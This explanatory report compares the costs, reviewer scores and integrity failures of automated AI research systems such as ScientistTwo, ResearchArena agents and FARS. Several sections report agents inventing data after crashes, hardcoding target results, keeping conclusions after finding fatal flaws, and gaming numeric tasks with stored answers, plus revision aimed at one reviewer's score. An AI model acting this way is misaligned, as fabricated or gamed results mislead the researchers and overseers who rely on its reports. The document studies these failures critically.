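ScientistTwo, which Google released in September 2026, has much stronger results. It takes a problem and the code from a published paper and tries to improve on the paper's method. Nam and colleagues gave it 107 problems from papers at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, a third leading conference. The ICML papers were all spotlights, accepted papers that the organizers had singled out.

The system first lists the weaknesses of the published method and proposes ideas for fixing them, ranked by novelty. It tests the best ones on a small part of the benchmark, drops the failures and runs the rest in full. It then uses the results to develop further ideas. Once it has chosen the best method, it removes parts one at a time to see which ones matter, and writes a paper. An automated reviewer called ScholarPeer criticizes and scores the draft. If the score is below 8, the system runs extra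 experiments to answer the criticism and revises the paper. A final check can send the project back to the search for a better method.

ScientistTwo beat the published result on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. Some improvements were small. For example, a new forecasting method reduced one measure of average error by 2.5%, from 0.1940 to 0.1892, and another by 0.2%, from 0.2492 to 0.2488.

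Beating a published result can also take less invention than it seems to. Nam and colleagues compared ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, a system that adjusts existing code. AutoSOTA had the smaller median gain overall, at 2.7%. On four ICLR problems, however, its median gain was 5.0% and ScientistTwo's was 2.2%, even though each of AutoSOTA's changes altered just a few lines of settings.

The claim that ScientistTwo's papers score higher than accepted human-written papers depends on which comparison is used. This table gives the Stanford reviewer's average scores and the share of papers it accepted.

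| Source of the problems | Original human papers | ScientistTwo's papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 5.2, 60.0% of 5 | 5.4, 75.0% of 4 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 5.5, 76.3% of 38 | 5.6, 75.8% of 33 |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 6.1, 96.9% of 64 | 5.7, 69.4% of 49 |

The ICLR groups are too small to compare. For NeurIPS, the difference of 0.1 points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.17, and the acceptance rates are nearly equal. The spotlight papers scored clearly higher than ScientistTwo's, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge. All 107 human originals averaged about 5.8, slightly above ScientistTwo's 5.7. It is fairer to say that ScientistTwo's papers scored about as well as ordinary accepted papers, which is still a large advance. Seven earlier systems averaged between 2.4 and 4.1 with the same reviewer, and none had a paper accepted.

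ScholarPeer's scores are higher than the Stanford reviewer's, with an average of 7.5 and 91.9% of papers accepted, but ScientistTwo revises its papers to satisfy ScholarPeer and doesn't use the Stanford reviewer for revisions. Nam and colleagues scored the 49 ICML-based papers with both reviewers at each stage.

| Rounds of revision | ScholarPeer | Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2, 46.9% accepted | 5.6, 49.0% accepted |
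| 1 | 6.9, 79.6% accepted | 5.8, 73.5% accepted |
| 2 | 7.6, 93.9% accepted | 5.7, 69.4% accepted |

The first round raised scores from both reviewers. The second raised ScholarPeer's average by another 0.7 points, while the Stanford average fell by 0.1. By then the system was probably learning to raise one reviewer's scores instead of improving the research. A developer who had only ScholarPeer's scores would have paid for the second round and reported a higher yield.

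Nam and colleagues also asked nine experienced researchers to rate the 33 NeurIPS-based papers. The researchers gave them an average of 3.7 out of 5 for overall readiness for a leading conference. When they compared each paper with a human one, the average was 3.0, which means no preference. They favored ScientistTwo's papers for the range of experiments and very slightly favored the human papers for the soundness of the method. These ratings are better evidence of parity than the automated scores, although the reviewers answered the developers' questionnaire and didn't have to decide which papers a conference should accept.

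Integrity checks can catch problems that reviewers miss when they read only the manuscript. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) introduced Google's CoE Audit, an automated protocol for checking AI-generated papers. It reruns the code to confirm the reported scores, looks for rule-breaking in the code, verifies that the references exist, and compares the described method with the code. Nam and colleagues applied it to 49 papers, and all passed every check, with no invented references among 1,814.

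ScientistTwo passed partly because it has separate agents to find and repair the faults the audit checks for. Without them, 19 of 1,840 references were invented, the description matched the code in only 39 of 50 papers, and one of the 50 got its result by breaking the rules. These repairs improve the papers even if they are made to pass the audit, but a paper can pass all four checks with a badly designed experiment or an unimportant result.

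A paper took two to three days and cost an average of $3,765 in model use and rented computers, about 150 times as much as a $25 run of the template-free AI Scientist. Nam and colleagues measured the cost on 33 NeurIPS problems. The system solved the same number from that conference, so the average probably leaves out failures. If all 107 attempts cost the same, the total would be about $403,000, or $4,700 for each of the 86 papers and $6,500 for each of the 62 that the Stanford reviewer accepted.

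That last figure depends on how lenient the reviewer is. Correcting the 72.1% acceptance rate with the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured gives an estimate that 84% of the papers are acceptable. If the acceptance rate were 63%, which is within the sampling error for 86 papers, the estimate would be 46%. The cost per acceptable paper could therefore be anywhere from about $5,600 to $10,200, before allowing for any bias toward AI-written text. These figures exclude the work of the human researchers who chose each problem and wrote the code that ScientistTwo started from.

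## Independent reruns and comparisons under equal conditions

Most of the cost figures so far come from the systems' developers, who also chose the topics, models and settings. Outsiders have since run some of the same software on their own topics, and several research groups have given competing systems the same tasks. Their costs per paper are mostly lower than the developers'. They also found more problems in the papers, usually by inspecting the code.

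### An outside test of The AI Scientist

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the original, template-based version of the AI Scientist. Baumgart, a third-year undergraduate who programmed well but knew only basic machine learning, set the system up and ran it. The research topic was cutting the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. The template trained a simple recommendation algorithm on 100,000 film ratings, a job small enough for an ordinary processor. The researchers supplied two ideas, and the system used GPT-4o to add ten more.

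Five of the twelve ideas failed because the system couldn't fix its own code. The other seven became manuscripts of six to eight pages. The run cost $42 in OpenAI charges, or $6 per manuscript, excluding electricity and the university's computers.

In Sakana AI's own runs, GPT-4o's papers cost $20 each. Papers in the outside test cost less partly because 58% of ideas became manuscripts, compared with 29% in Sakana's runs. Each idea also cost less, at $3.50 instead of $5.84, and Beel and colleagues note that their experiments were simpler than Sakana's. A lenient novelty check may partly explain the 58% rate. The system labeled all twelve ideas as new, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training a model on a few examples at a time. It also missed earlier papers by Beel and Baumgart on e-fold cross-validation, one of the two supplied ideas, although the database it searched listed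 them under exactly that name.

Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Four had missing or misplaced figures, repeated passages or unfinished sections, including one with the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The median manuscript cited five sources, and only 5 of the 34 total references dated from 2020 or later.

The experiments had more serious problems. In the test of e-fold cross-validation, a way to estimate how well a model performs using less energy, the system was supposed to compare four settings but used only the first. It also never reran the standard method for comparison. The manuscript still presented the new method as better, which is impossible because the method is designed only to save energy. Another manuscript offered a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence that an algorithm was energy-efficient, even though memory use had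 increased.

The system's automated reviewer rejected all seven manuscripts but missed their most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, although conferences had accepted five of the ten, so its rejections are weak evidence about quality. Beel and colleagues compared the manuscripts to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They thought such a paper might pass a university course if nobody checked the code, but a reputable conference would reject it.

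The $6 also excludes human labor. Writing the template took 15 hours, and thinking up the first ideas, checking the output and refining the results took about 10 more, or roughly 3.6 hours per manuscript in total, not counting 5 hours of installation. At any wage above $1.70 an hour, this labor costs more than the model did. It costs $54 per manuscript at $15 an hour and $179 at the $50 an hour used in earlier examples, about 30 times the model bill. A longer run would spread the template work over more papers, but the other 10 hours alone amount to 1.4 hours per manuscript, or $21 at $15 an hour, so labor would probably remain the main expense.

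Beel and colleagues estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to produce a similar paper, and an experienced researcher 10 to 20. At $15 an hour, the student's paper would cost $300 to $600, while the system and its human helpers would cost about $60. The saving is therefore 80% to 90%, compared with 98% or more using the $6 figure. The researchers guessed the hours without timing a student, and their estimates are for a paper that would be of little use to most people.

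### MLR-Bench

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran the template-free AI Scientist-v2 and their own MLR-Agent on the same ten tasks, each based on the theme of an ICLR 2025 workshop. MLR-Agent is a simple program in which a language model proposes an idea and writes the paper, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs the experiments. Both systems used o4-mini for ideas and writing. The average paper cost $1.88 with AI Scientist-v2 and $1.15 with MLR-Agent. The experiments ran on the researchers' own server, and these averages appear to cover only model use.

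Stronger models made the papers more expensive but didn't always improve their scores. Replacing o4-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised MLR-Agent's cost to $2.40 per paper and its average score from 3.95 to 4.70 out of 10. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cost was $1.24 per paper and the average score was 3.75, lower than with o4-mini. All three averages were below 6, the threshold Chen and colleagues set for acceptance.

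These scores are averages from two automated reviewers that ranked the two systems in opposite order. A Gemini model gave AI Scientist-v2's papers 5.0 and MLR-Agent's 2.2. A Claude model gave them 3.5 and 5.7, favoring MLR-Agent, whose experiments another Claude model had run. The averages, 4.25 and 3.95, are close only because the reviewers' differences offset each other, so they don't show which system is better value.

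Both reviewers could see the code, and in eight of the ten tasks they found that Claude Code's results came from synthetic or placeholder data. In the logs, when a program crashed or software was missing, the agent generated plausible numbers and carried on, even when its instructions told it not to invent results. Almost all of AI Scientist-v2's papers contained invented results and described methods that the code didn't implement. Half of MLR-Agent's papers also cited sources that don't exist or got their details wrong.

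Made-up results affect the price of these papers as well as their quality. A model can invent a table of numbers in seconds without a graphics processor, so these papers were cheap partly because the experiments never ran. If only two in ten papers contain real results, a price of $1.15 per paper becomes $5.75 per paper with real results, and somebody would still have to find those two. The human expert reviewers caught some made-up results because the numbers looked unrealistic, but the automated reviewers caught more by reading the code and logs.

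### The NanoResearch cost table

*NanoResearch*, a May 2026 paper, separates the cost of model calls from the cost of GPU time. It introduces a system that reuses lessons from earlier runs, such as how it fixed a bug. The system's developers ran the comparison themselves under equal conditions, so it is not an independent test. They used 20 topics in seven areas of machine learning and valued a GPU-hour at $2. The costs below are averages per topic.

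| System | Tokens | Model calls | GPU-hours | GPU cost | Total | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 750,000 | $3.75 | 1.15 | $2.29 | $6.04 | 50% |
| EvoScientist | 428,000 | $0.91 | 1.02 | $2.03 | $2.94 | 75% |
| NanoResearch, first round | 117,000 | $0.65 | 1.75 | $3.51 | $4.16 | 100% |
| NanoResearch, second round | 92,000 | $0.28 | 1.13 | $2.26 | $2.54 | 100% |
| NanoResearch, third round | 73,000 | $0.24 | 0.60 | $1.19 | $1.43 | 100% |

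The lowest figure, $1.43, is for NanoResearch's third attempt at the same topic. A user with a new topic would pay $4.16 for the first paper, more than an EvoScientist attempt costs, and $8.13 in total to reach the third. If the averages include failed runs, accounting for completion rates raises the cost per completed paper to $12.08 for AI Scientist-v2 and $3.93 for EvoScientist. EvoScientist and NanoResearch would then cost about the same on a new topic.

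Leaving out GPU costs would make NanoResearch look much cheaper relative to AI Scientist-v2. In the first round, its model calls cost about a sixth as much as AI Scientist-v2's, but its total cost was about two thirds as much because it used more GPU time. GPUs account for more than 80% of NanoResearch's cost in every round.

The system also relies on feedback from its user after the planning, experiment and writing stages. In the test, a language model played the user, and the table lists no cost for this. A real user who spent five minutes on each stage would add $12.50 to every paper at $50 an hour, which is three times the first-round total.

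### Why one system has three prices

AI Scientist-v2 cost $1.88 per paper in one comparison and $6.04 in the other, while the second-hand estimates from 2025 were roughly $25 per run. Part of the gap comes from which costs are counted. The $6.04 includes the cost of processors, and without it the figure falls to $3.75. The choice of model also contributes, since the $25 estimate assumes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Chen and colleagues used the much cheaper o4-mini.

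The amount of searching probably matters most. Sakana AI allowed up to 57 experiments per paper for its 2025 workshop submissions. In the *NanoResearch* comparison, AI Scientist-v2 made an average of 68 model calls per topic. That would be barely more than one call for each of 57 experiments, even though the system has to write code for every experiment and then check the plots. These runs must have been much smaller, or many of them must have stopped early. Half never produced a paper. Chen and colleagues also made only one attempt at each task, whereas the successful workshop paper was the best of 24 drafts. The low prices are therefore for a reduced version of the process and don't show that the workshop result could be repeated for $2 or $6.

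### ResearchArena

The largest of these comparisons, the May 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, used general-purpose coding agents rather than a specialized research system. In its test, ResearchArena, the agents did the research with only short guidelines for each stage. The agents were Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

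Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, from compiler design to computer vision, for a total of 117 papers across all agents. For each paper, the agent had to find a gap in the literature, plan experiments, run them and write the paper. At each stage it scored its own work and could revise it up to three times. Eight topics required an RTX A6000 graphics processor, and the other five needed only an ordinary processor.

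The whole run cost about $1,000, or $9 per paper, roughly a hundredth of the reported cost of a FARS paper. Zhang and colleagues give only that total and don't specify whether it is based on list prices or subscriptions, or whether it includes processors, but their other figures allow some rough checks.

Claude Code took an average of 13.0 hours per paper, Codex 6.8 and Kimi Code 4.1, or about 930 hours for all 117 papers. If the papers that needed a GPU took the average time and occupied it throughout, they used about 570 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that would be $1,150, more than the entire reported cost of $1,000. The A6000 is an older and cheaper card, so the actual cost was probably lower. If the $1,000 excludes GPU time, adding it would raise the average cost per paper to about $11 at 50 cents an hour or $18 at $2 an hour.

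The price of the model calls is harder to estimate. Research agents took an average of 92 steps per task in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. If an agent re-read 100,000 tokens of history at each step, the cache reads alone would cost $4.60 at the list price for Opus 4.8. New text would cost extra, so $9 at list price is possible for a short run, but it seems low for runs that averaged 13 hours and included several rounds of revision. A round total of $1,000 for three companies' agents would also be consistent with a few months of subscriptions. If Zhang and colleagues paid for subscriptions, and their discount was similar to the factors of six to eleven in the autoformalization project, the list price would be $50 to $100 per paper.

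### Scores before and after reviewers saw the code

Zhang and colleagues had the papers reviewed in three ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which barely separates accepted from rejected human-written papers, read only the manuscripts. All three coding agents reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and raw results, and looked up its references online. Two of the researchers also went through each paper and its files by hand. The table gives averages for each agent's 39 papers.

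| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or settings don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Departures from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

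All three agents scored lower when reviewers could see the code, and Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared. But the reviewers were also different, so the drop can't be attributed to the code alone. Codex gave an average score of 2.9, while Kimi Code gave 5.7. Kimi Code scored each agent's papers higher on average than the Stanford reviewer had, even though it could see the files. To isolate the effect of the code, the same agents would have had to review the manuscripts without it.

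Having the files also didn't guarantee that automated reviewers would use them well. In a paper on how compiler steps interact, Claude Code claimed to have tested 87 programs, but its files supported only 20. Reviewers who had those files still gave the paper an average of 5.3, well above Claude Code's average. They gave 2.7 to a Kimi Code paper on adapting image models to new conditions. For that paper, the agent had written its target results into the code and generated the "measurements" by adding random variation to them.

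The manual inspection is therefore the stronger evidence, though its categories are broad. A paper counts as a mismatch if its results are invented or if a setting in the text differs from the one in the code. A faulty reference can be a real paper cited with the wrong details. So the 77% for Kimi Code isn't the share of its papers with made-up data, although the inspection found that the agent often made data up.

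An experiment counted as underpowered if it was too limited to support the paper's conclusion, for instance because it used one small dataset where several were needed, or a single run of a process that varies by chance. Codex avoided most false claims by planning about half as many experiments as Claude Code and presenting many of its papers as pilot studies, which made them honest but thin. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time on them, partly because it skipped some of the work. Skipped work also partly explains the low bills in MLR-Bench.

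The errors raise the cost per usable paper. About 44 of the 117 papers had results or settings that didn't match their files. Dividing the $1,000 by the other 73 gives about $14 per paper, but many of those 73 were underpowered or had faulty references.

Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference, though a larger batch might contain a few. If one paper in 40 were good enough, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none among 117. At that rate an acceptable paper would cost about $340, so the true cost is probably higher.

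The bar for acceptance was also high. The form for the reviews with code required an 8, while the accepted human papers in the Stanford comparison averaged only 6.5 from their conference reviewers. The best of the 117 papers averaged 6, and counting it as a success would put the cost at $1,000 per acceptable paper. The human papers were not reviewed with code, so it is unclear how many would have scored above 6.

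### More computing power

Zhang and colleagues tested whether weak hardware explained the weak experiments. They had Codex write new papers on the eight topics that needed graphics processors, again three per topic, with the same budget but H100s instead of the A6000. The average score with code and logs fell from about 4.5 to 4.3. It rose on three topics, stayed level on one and fell on four, with the biggest drop, one point, on datasets and benchmarks.

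This test is good evidence that faster processors alone don't improve Codex's papers. It is weaker evidence about the other agents, because Codex planned the fewest experiments and so had the least use for extra capacity. Claude Code's experiments were underpowered in 33% of its papers on topics that needed graphics processors and in 13% of its other papers, which suggests it might have gained more. The test also doesn't show what an agent could do with more time.

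The upgrade would have been expensive for anyone renting the hardware, and the resulting papers scored no better than the $9 ones. The setup description lists one H100, but the detailed results refer to eight. If each run kept eight busy for Codex's usual 6.8 hours, it used 54 GPU-hours, which would cost $109 to rent at $2 per GPU-hour, or $374 at Amazon's list price.

### Newer models

Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and K2.5 were recent when ResearchArena appeared, but stronger models have come out since. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, from August 2026, tested some of the newer ones. It paired eight models with coding agents and gave each pair 100 tasks from seven scientific fields. Each task described what was known and what remained unsolved about a question, but withheld the published answer. The agent had a numerical target in 30 of the tasks and no score to aim for in the other 70.

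An automated judge read the complete record of each run, including the code, data and logs, and looked for 45 kinds of failure. On 50 runs that human experts also examined, the judge agreed with them 92% of the time about whether a given failure was present. The table shows how often five of the failures occurred, for five of the models and for all eight together.

| Failure, share of runs | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5-mini | All eight |
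|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented results | 3% | 3% | 6% | 36% | 6% | 16% |
| Invented methods or citations | 14% | 27% | 22% | 44% | 66% | 39% |
| Code differs from the method described | 63% | 74% | 70% | 87% | 54% | 72% |
| Exaggerated claims or hidden negative results | 86% | 77% | 72% | 80% | 69% | 78% |
| Agent found a serious flaw but kept its conclusion | 84% | 82% | 84% | 92% | 87% | 83% |

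The strongest models now rarely invent results outright. In MLR-Bench, invented results affected eight tasks in ten, so the improvement is large even allowing for the different tasks and definitions. Crashes and other software problems have also become a minor issue, making up 8% of the failures the judge recorded. In early 2025, Beel and colleagues lost five of twelve ideas to coding errors. With a strong 2026 model, the cost per attempt should therefore be much closer to the cost per manuscript.

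Exaggeration hasn't declined in the same way. Opus 4.8 had one of the lowest rates of invented results but the second-highest rate of exaggerated claims. Its code differed from the method it described in 63% of runs. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 31% mismatch rate for Opus 4.6 in ResearchArena, because the tasks, definitions and judges were different, but it doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away.

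The high rates call for some caution because the judge may have reported small faults that a human reviewer would accept. Software normally sent back any report that listed fewer than 28 problems, and the judge then had to find at least five more than before. The differences between models are more reliable than the absolute rates, since the judge worked under the same rules for every model.

In the most common failure, which occurred in 83% of runs, the agent identified a serious problem in its own work but left the conclusion unchanged. One agent reported that a simple method predicted a building's heating and cooling needs with 22.4% less error than a neural network. In its review of the paper, it noted that the network had almost certainly failed to train, which made the main finding "uninterpretable". Retraining the network or adding a basic comparison would have taken little effort,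 but the agent did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

Giving an agent a clear target doesn't solve the problem either. In one of the 30 tasks with a numerical score, an agent had to learn the solution of an equation from examples. It noticed that the instructions contained the exact formula, submitted that, and achieved almost no error without reading the training data. Another agent, which had to search for the best design of a quantum error-correcting code, submitted a program that printed a stored answer and had the real search switched off by default. A reviewer who saw only the scores would have counted both as successes.

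*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* does not establish whether better scaffolds could fix these failures without better models. The checking and repair agents in Google's ScientistTwo suggest that better scaffolds can fix some of these failures, though it is unknown how much of that system's high cost per paper comes from the checking. None of the comparisons in this section includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

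## Large deployments: FARS and a study of 900 agents

In 2026, two projects ran AI researchers continuously for weeks and published what they wrote, including the weak papers. The first was FARS (Fully Automated Research System), built by the company Analemma. Its public run began on February 12, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026). FARS finished 166 papers about AI in 417 hours, and human experts later reviewed 140 of them. In the second project, 936 agents shared a server for their papers and reviewed each other's work.

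### How FARS writes a paper

Analemma gave FARS nine starting topics, such as memory for AI agents and continual learning, which means training a model on new data without erasing what it learned earlier. FARS could also choose its own topics, and 94 of the 166 papers were outside the original nine. Each paper is short and tests a single hypothesis, and a paper with a negative result still counts as finished.

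The work has four stages: ideation, planning, experiments and writing. Four agents handle ideation. One searches papers and public code for gaps and drafts a proposal. Another summarizes the papers it finds, a third argues against weak ideas, and a fourth accepts the proposal, rejects it or sends it back for revision. After repeated failures, the system goes ahead with its best draft. Every proposal must fit a fixed computing budget and require no human data labeling.

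In the planning stage, an agent turns the proposal into an ordered list of experiments that software can check for missing parts. Analemma added this stage because agents that receive a whole study at once tend to rush through it or declare it finished after a shallow attempt. The list starts with setting up the software and running existing methods for comparison, then moves on to running the new method and deciding whether the results justify more analysis.

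The experiment stage handles one item on the list at a time. An agent explains how it will do the work, and a second agent checks the plan against the proposal until it approves. The first agent then runs the code, and the system checks that the results are complete. If the main experiments don't support the hypothesis, the system writes up the negative result and skips the extra analysis, which saves GPU time.

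In the last stage, one agent works out which claims the results can support and links each claim to its evidence. Another writes the paper and checks its numbers against the saved results.

FARS's reported cost also leaves out the preparation of its software environment, its stored copies of common models and datasets, and its reference guides to 19 areas of machine-learning practice.

### What the run cost

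The FARS run used 21.6 billion tokens and cost about $186,000, including GPUs and model use. That is about 130 million tokens and $1,120 per paper, and FARS produced a new paper every two and a half hours. The totals presumably include projects that never became papers. The papers' ID numbers go up to at least 328, so FARS may have started about twice as many projects as it finished.

Some accounts give lower figures because they cover only the first 100 papers. Zhang and colleagues cite $104,000, and the survey by Kong and colleagues cites 11.4 billion tokens.

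| | First 100 papers | Other 66 papers | All 166 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $104,000 | $82,000 | $186,000 |
| Tokens | 11.4 billion | 10.2 billion | 21.6 billion |
| Cost per paper | $1,040 | $1,240 | $1,120 |
| Tokens per paper | 114 million | 155 million | 130 million |

The later papers cost 19% more each and used 36% more tokens, so running the system for longer didn't make papers cheaper. The comparison is approximate because work on some later papers had probably begun before the first 100 were finished, and the earlier total includes the money already spent on that work.

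### GPUs and tokens

Analemma did not publish a breakdown of the bill, but the size of its cluster allows an estimate. Using 160 GPUs for 417 hours comes to 66,720 GPU-hours. The table shows how much of the bill would be left for tokens at three GPU rental rates, assuming that Analemma paid for the whole cluster throughout the run.

| Assumed rate per GPU-hour | GPU cost | GPU share of the bill | Left for tokens | Implied price per million tokens |
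|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $66,720 | 36% | $119,280 | $5.52 |
| $2.00 | $133,440 | 72% | $52,560 | $2.43 |
| $2.50 | $166,800 | 90% | $19,200 | $0.89 |

If each GPU cost $2 an hour, the average paper cost about $800 in GPU time and $320 in tokens. The rate can't have been above $2.79, or the GPUs alone would have cost more than the entire bill. Public prices are often higher. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a page about its computing cluster, values 810,100 GPU-hours at $2.7 million, or about $3.33 each. Analemma therefore either got a good price or paid for only part of its cluster's time.

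Two rough estimates of FARS's token price differ widely. In their autoformalization project, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues paid an average of 92 cents per million tokens at list prices, mostly for cheap cached text. At that price, FARS's tokens would have cost $20,000. The later FARS papers each used about 40 million more tokens than the earlier ones and cost about $200 more. If GPU costs per paper stayed the same, tokens cost about $5 per million, or $108,000 for the whole run. That is probably too high, since projects that use more tokens are likely to need more GPU time. GPUs could therefore account for about 40% to 90% of the bill, and 70% is a reasonable middle estimate.

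### Why it cost a hundred times more than the cheapest papers

FARS's papers cost over a hundred times as much as the $9 papers in ResearchArena. Much of the difference comes from FARS's GPU cluster, which costs money even when it is idle. FARS had about 400 GPU-hours available for each paper, while the first AI Scientist used about four.

Token use explains most of the rest. FARS used 130 million tokens per paper, over 170 times as many as AI Scientist-v2 used per topic in the *NanoResearch* comparison. Its agents review proposals, experiment plans, results and drafts, and each review requires reading more text. On the $2 estimate, a FARS paper would cost about $320 even if GPUs were free, or 35 times the ResearchArena figure of $9. Part of that gap may come from differences in accounting, since it is unclear what the $9 covers.

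The extra spending didn't lead to higher scores from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. Zhang and colleagues used it to score 102 FARS papers, which averaged 5.06, between the averages for Codex and Claude Code in ResearchArena. Nam and colleagues report that ScientistTwo's papers, which cost more than three times as much as FARS's, did score higher. The human reviewers in Analemma's study read only FARS papers, so FARS's papers could still be better in ways the automated reviewer misses.

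### What human reviewers thought of the papers

Analemma advertised for volunteer reviewers on social media and received 583 applications. It chose 88 people, all of whom had reviewed papers before and most of whom were doctoral students. Between March 21 and April 12, 2026, 55 of them submitted 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. Analemma gave the reviewers access to each paper's code, logs and raw results and asked them to check the paper's claims against these files.

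Reviewers rated the papers on the ICLR conference's scale, which has only even numbers from 0 to 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The average rating was 3.17 and the median was 2. Reviewers reported integrity problems, such as invented results or citations, much more often in the papers they rated lowest.

| Rating | Share of the 282 reviews | Reviews at this rating that flagged an integrity problem |
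|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 17.7% | 2.0% |
| 8 or 10 | 0% | |

On a four-point scale, the papers averaged 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution to the field. Contribution correlated most closely with the overall rating, at 0.74, compared with 0.45 for presentation, so better writing would probably do little to raise the yield. Reviewers criticized the experiments in 93% of reviews, including every review that gave a 6. They most often complained that a paper used too few datasets or that its result might not hold in other settings.

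Reviewers flagged integrity problems in 47 reviews, covering 39 papers, or 27.9% of the papers under review. At least 31 of the 39 were flagged by only one reviewer, although most papers in the study had two or three. Either some of the flags were false alarms or the other reviewers missed real problems. Based on the reviewers' comments, a model classified 21 reviews as describing fabricated results, 22 as describing methods or comparisons that didn't exist or didn't match the code, and 16 as describing false citations. Sixty-four reviews described faulty experimental designs, such as unfair comparisons, but reviewers usually treated these as weaknesses rather than breaches of integrity.

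The widely shared paper "Cap-and-Spill" claimed to speed up models that divide their work among many smaller networks, called experts, but its comparison was faulty. The existing method reserved space for 43 tokens per expert, most of it empty. The new method first sent up to 16 tokens per expert, then any left over. The blogger leimao, in *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*, noticed that the second step would need space for the other 27, so the method shouldn't save any work. He asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to examine the code. Claude found that the second step had room for only 16 tokens, so some tokens could be lost. It attributed the whole speed-up to defects in the code for the existing method, which made the processors wait for each other 17 times per call instead of four.

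### The automated score and the limits of the human one

*FARS* also reports scores from the Stanford reviewer for 165 of the papers, which averaged 5.00, compared with 3.23 from the human reviewers when each paper counts equally. Pal and Mueller found that 75.7% of the first 103 papers had automated scores between 5 and 6, a range they labeled "acceptable". Only 11.4% of the papers averaged at least 6 from human reviewers.

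The two scales don't match exactly, since a human reviewer who thought a paper deserved a 5 had to choose 4 or 6. But rounding can move a score by at most one point, and the gap is nearly two points. The human scores are also more informative because the human reviewers had the code and the Stanford reviewer did not.

Still, reviewers chose which papers to read, unlike at a conference, and 26 of the 166 papers got no reviews. Two of the named reviewers also co-wrote the FARS paper. Reviewers used a language model to help with about three quarters of the reviews, mostly to summarize papers and polish the wording.

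Analemma also told reviewers not to penalize a paper for being short or having an unusual structure, and to treat a carefully disproved hypothesis as a full contribution. A 6 is probably easier to get under these rules than at ICLR, so the yield at a real conference would be lower. But the inspection of code and logs made the review stricter in one respect, because conference reviewers seldom look so closely for invented results.

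### The cost of an acceptable FARS paper

FARS's yield depends heavily on which reviews count. The table divides the $1,120 by five measures of it.

| Measure | Papers that passed | Yield | Cost per acceptable paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human rating of 6, all reviewed papers | 16 of 140 | 11.4% | $9,800 |
| Average human rating of 6, papers with one review | 14 of 45 | 31.1% | $3,600 |
| Average human rating of 6, papers with two or three reviews | 2 of 95 | 2.1% | $53,200 |
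| Stanford reviewer's score of 6 or more | 3 of 165 | 1.8% | $61,600 |
| Stanford review leaned toward acceptance | 22% of 102 | 22% | $5,100 |

The $9,800 figure is probably too low, because 14 of the 16 successful papers had just one reviewer, so a single generous score was enough for them to pass. More reviews would almost certainly have lowered some of their averages. A paper averaging below 6 could have risen to 6 only if a reviewer had given it an 8 or a 10, and no paper received either score.

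The figure of $53,200 has the opposite problem. Since 6 was the highest rating anyone gave, a paper with several reviews could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6. Conferences often accept papers with mixed scores. Three of the papers that Analemma presents as good examples each had ratings of 6, 6 and 4, so none of them counts as acceptable here. The estimate also depends on only two papers, so the true yield could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 7%, which gives a cost between $15,000 and more than $400,000.

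The reviewers also showed little sign of agreeing on which papers were good. Among papers with two or three reviews, 36 of the 237 ratings were 6s. Two papers received only 6s, compared with about one expected if the 6s had been assigned at random. Reviewers may have been better at recognizing the weakest papers, but their ratings are weak evidence of which papers were best.

A yield between 2% and 11% seems most likely under Analemma's rules, which means a cost of roughly $10,000 to $50,000 per acceptable paper, before counting the volunteer reviewers' time. If each of the 282 reviews took two hours and that time was worth $50 an hour, reviewing would add $28,200 and raise the lower figure from $9,800 to about $11,600. That is a small addition to a $186,000 bill, but if each paper cost $9, the same amount of reviewing would cost far more than the papers themselves.

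### A community of 936 agents

A larger study appeared on November 19, 2026. In *No. 036*, the newsletter writer Torres (2026) identifies it as *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors. alphaXiv, a company that runs a website for discussing research papers, led the work. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents produced 936 studies.

The study described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) began with one laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35. People ran the laboratories and provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but they were not supposed to write code, fix errors or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents used Claude models. The agents posted their studies to a shared server and talked in 229 chat rooms they had set up themselves. Most experiments used freely available language models with at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by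 current standards, so other agents could rerun the code.

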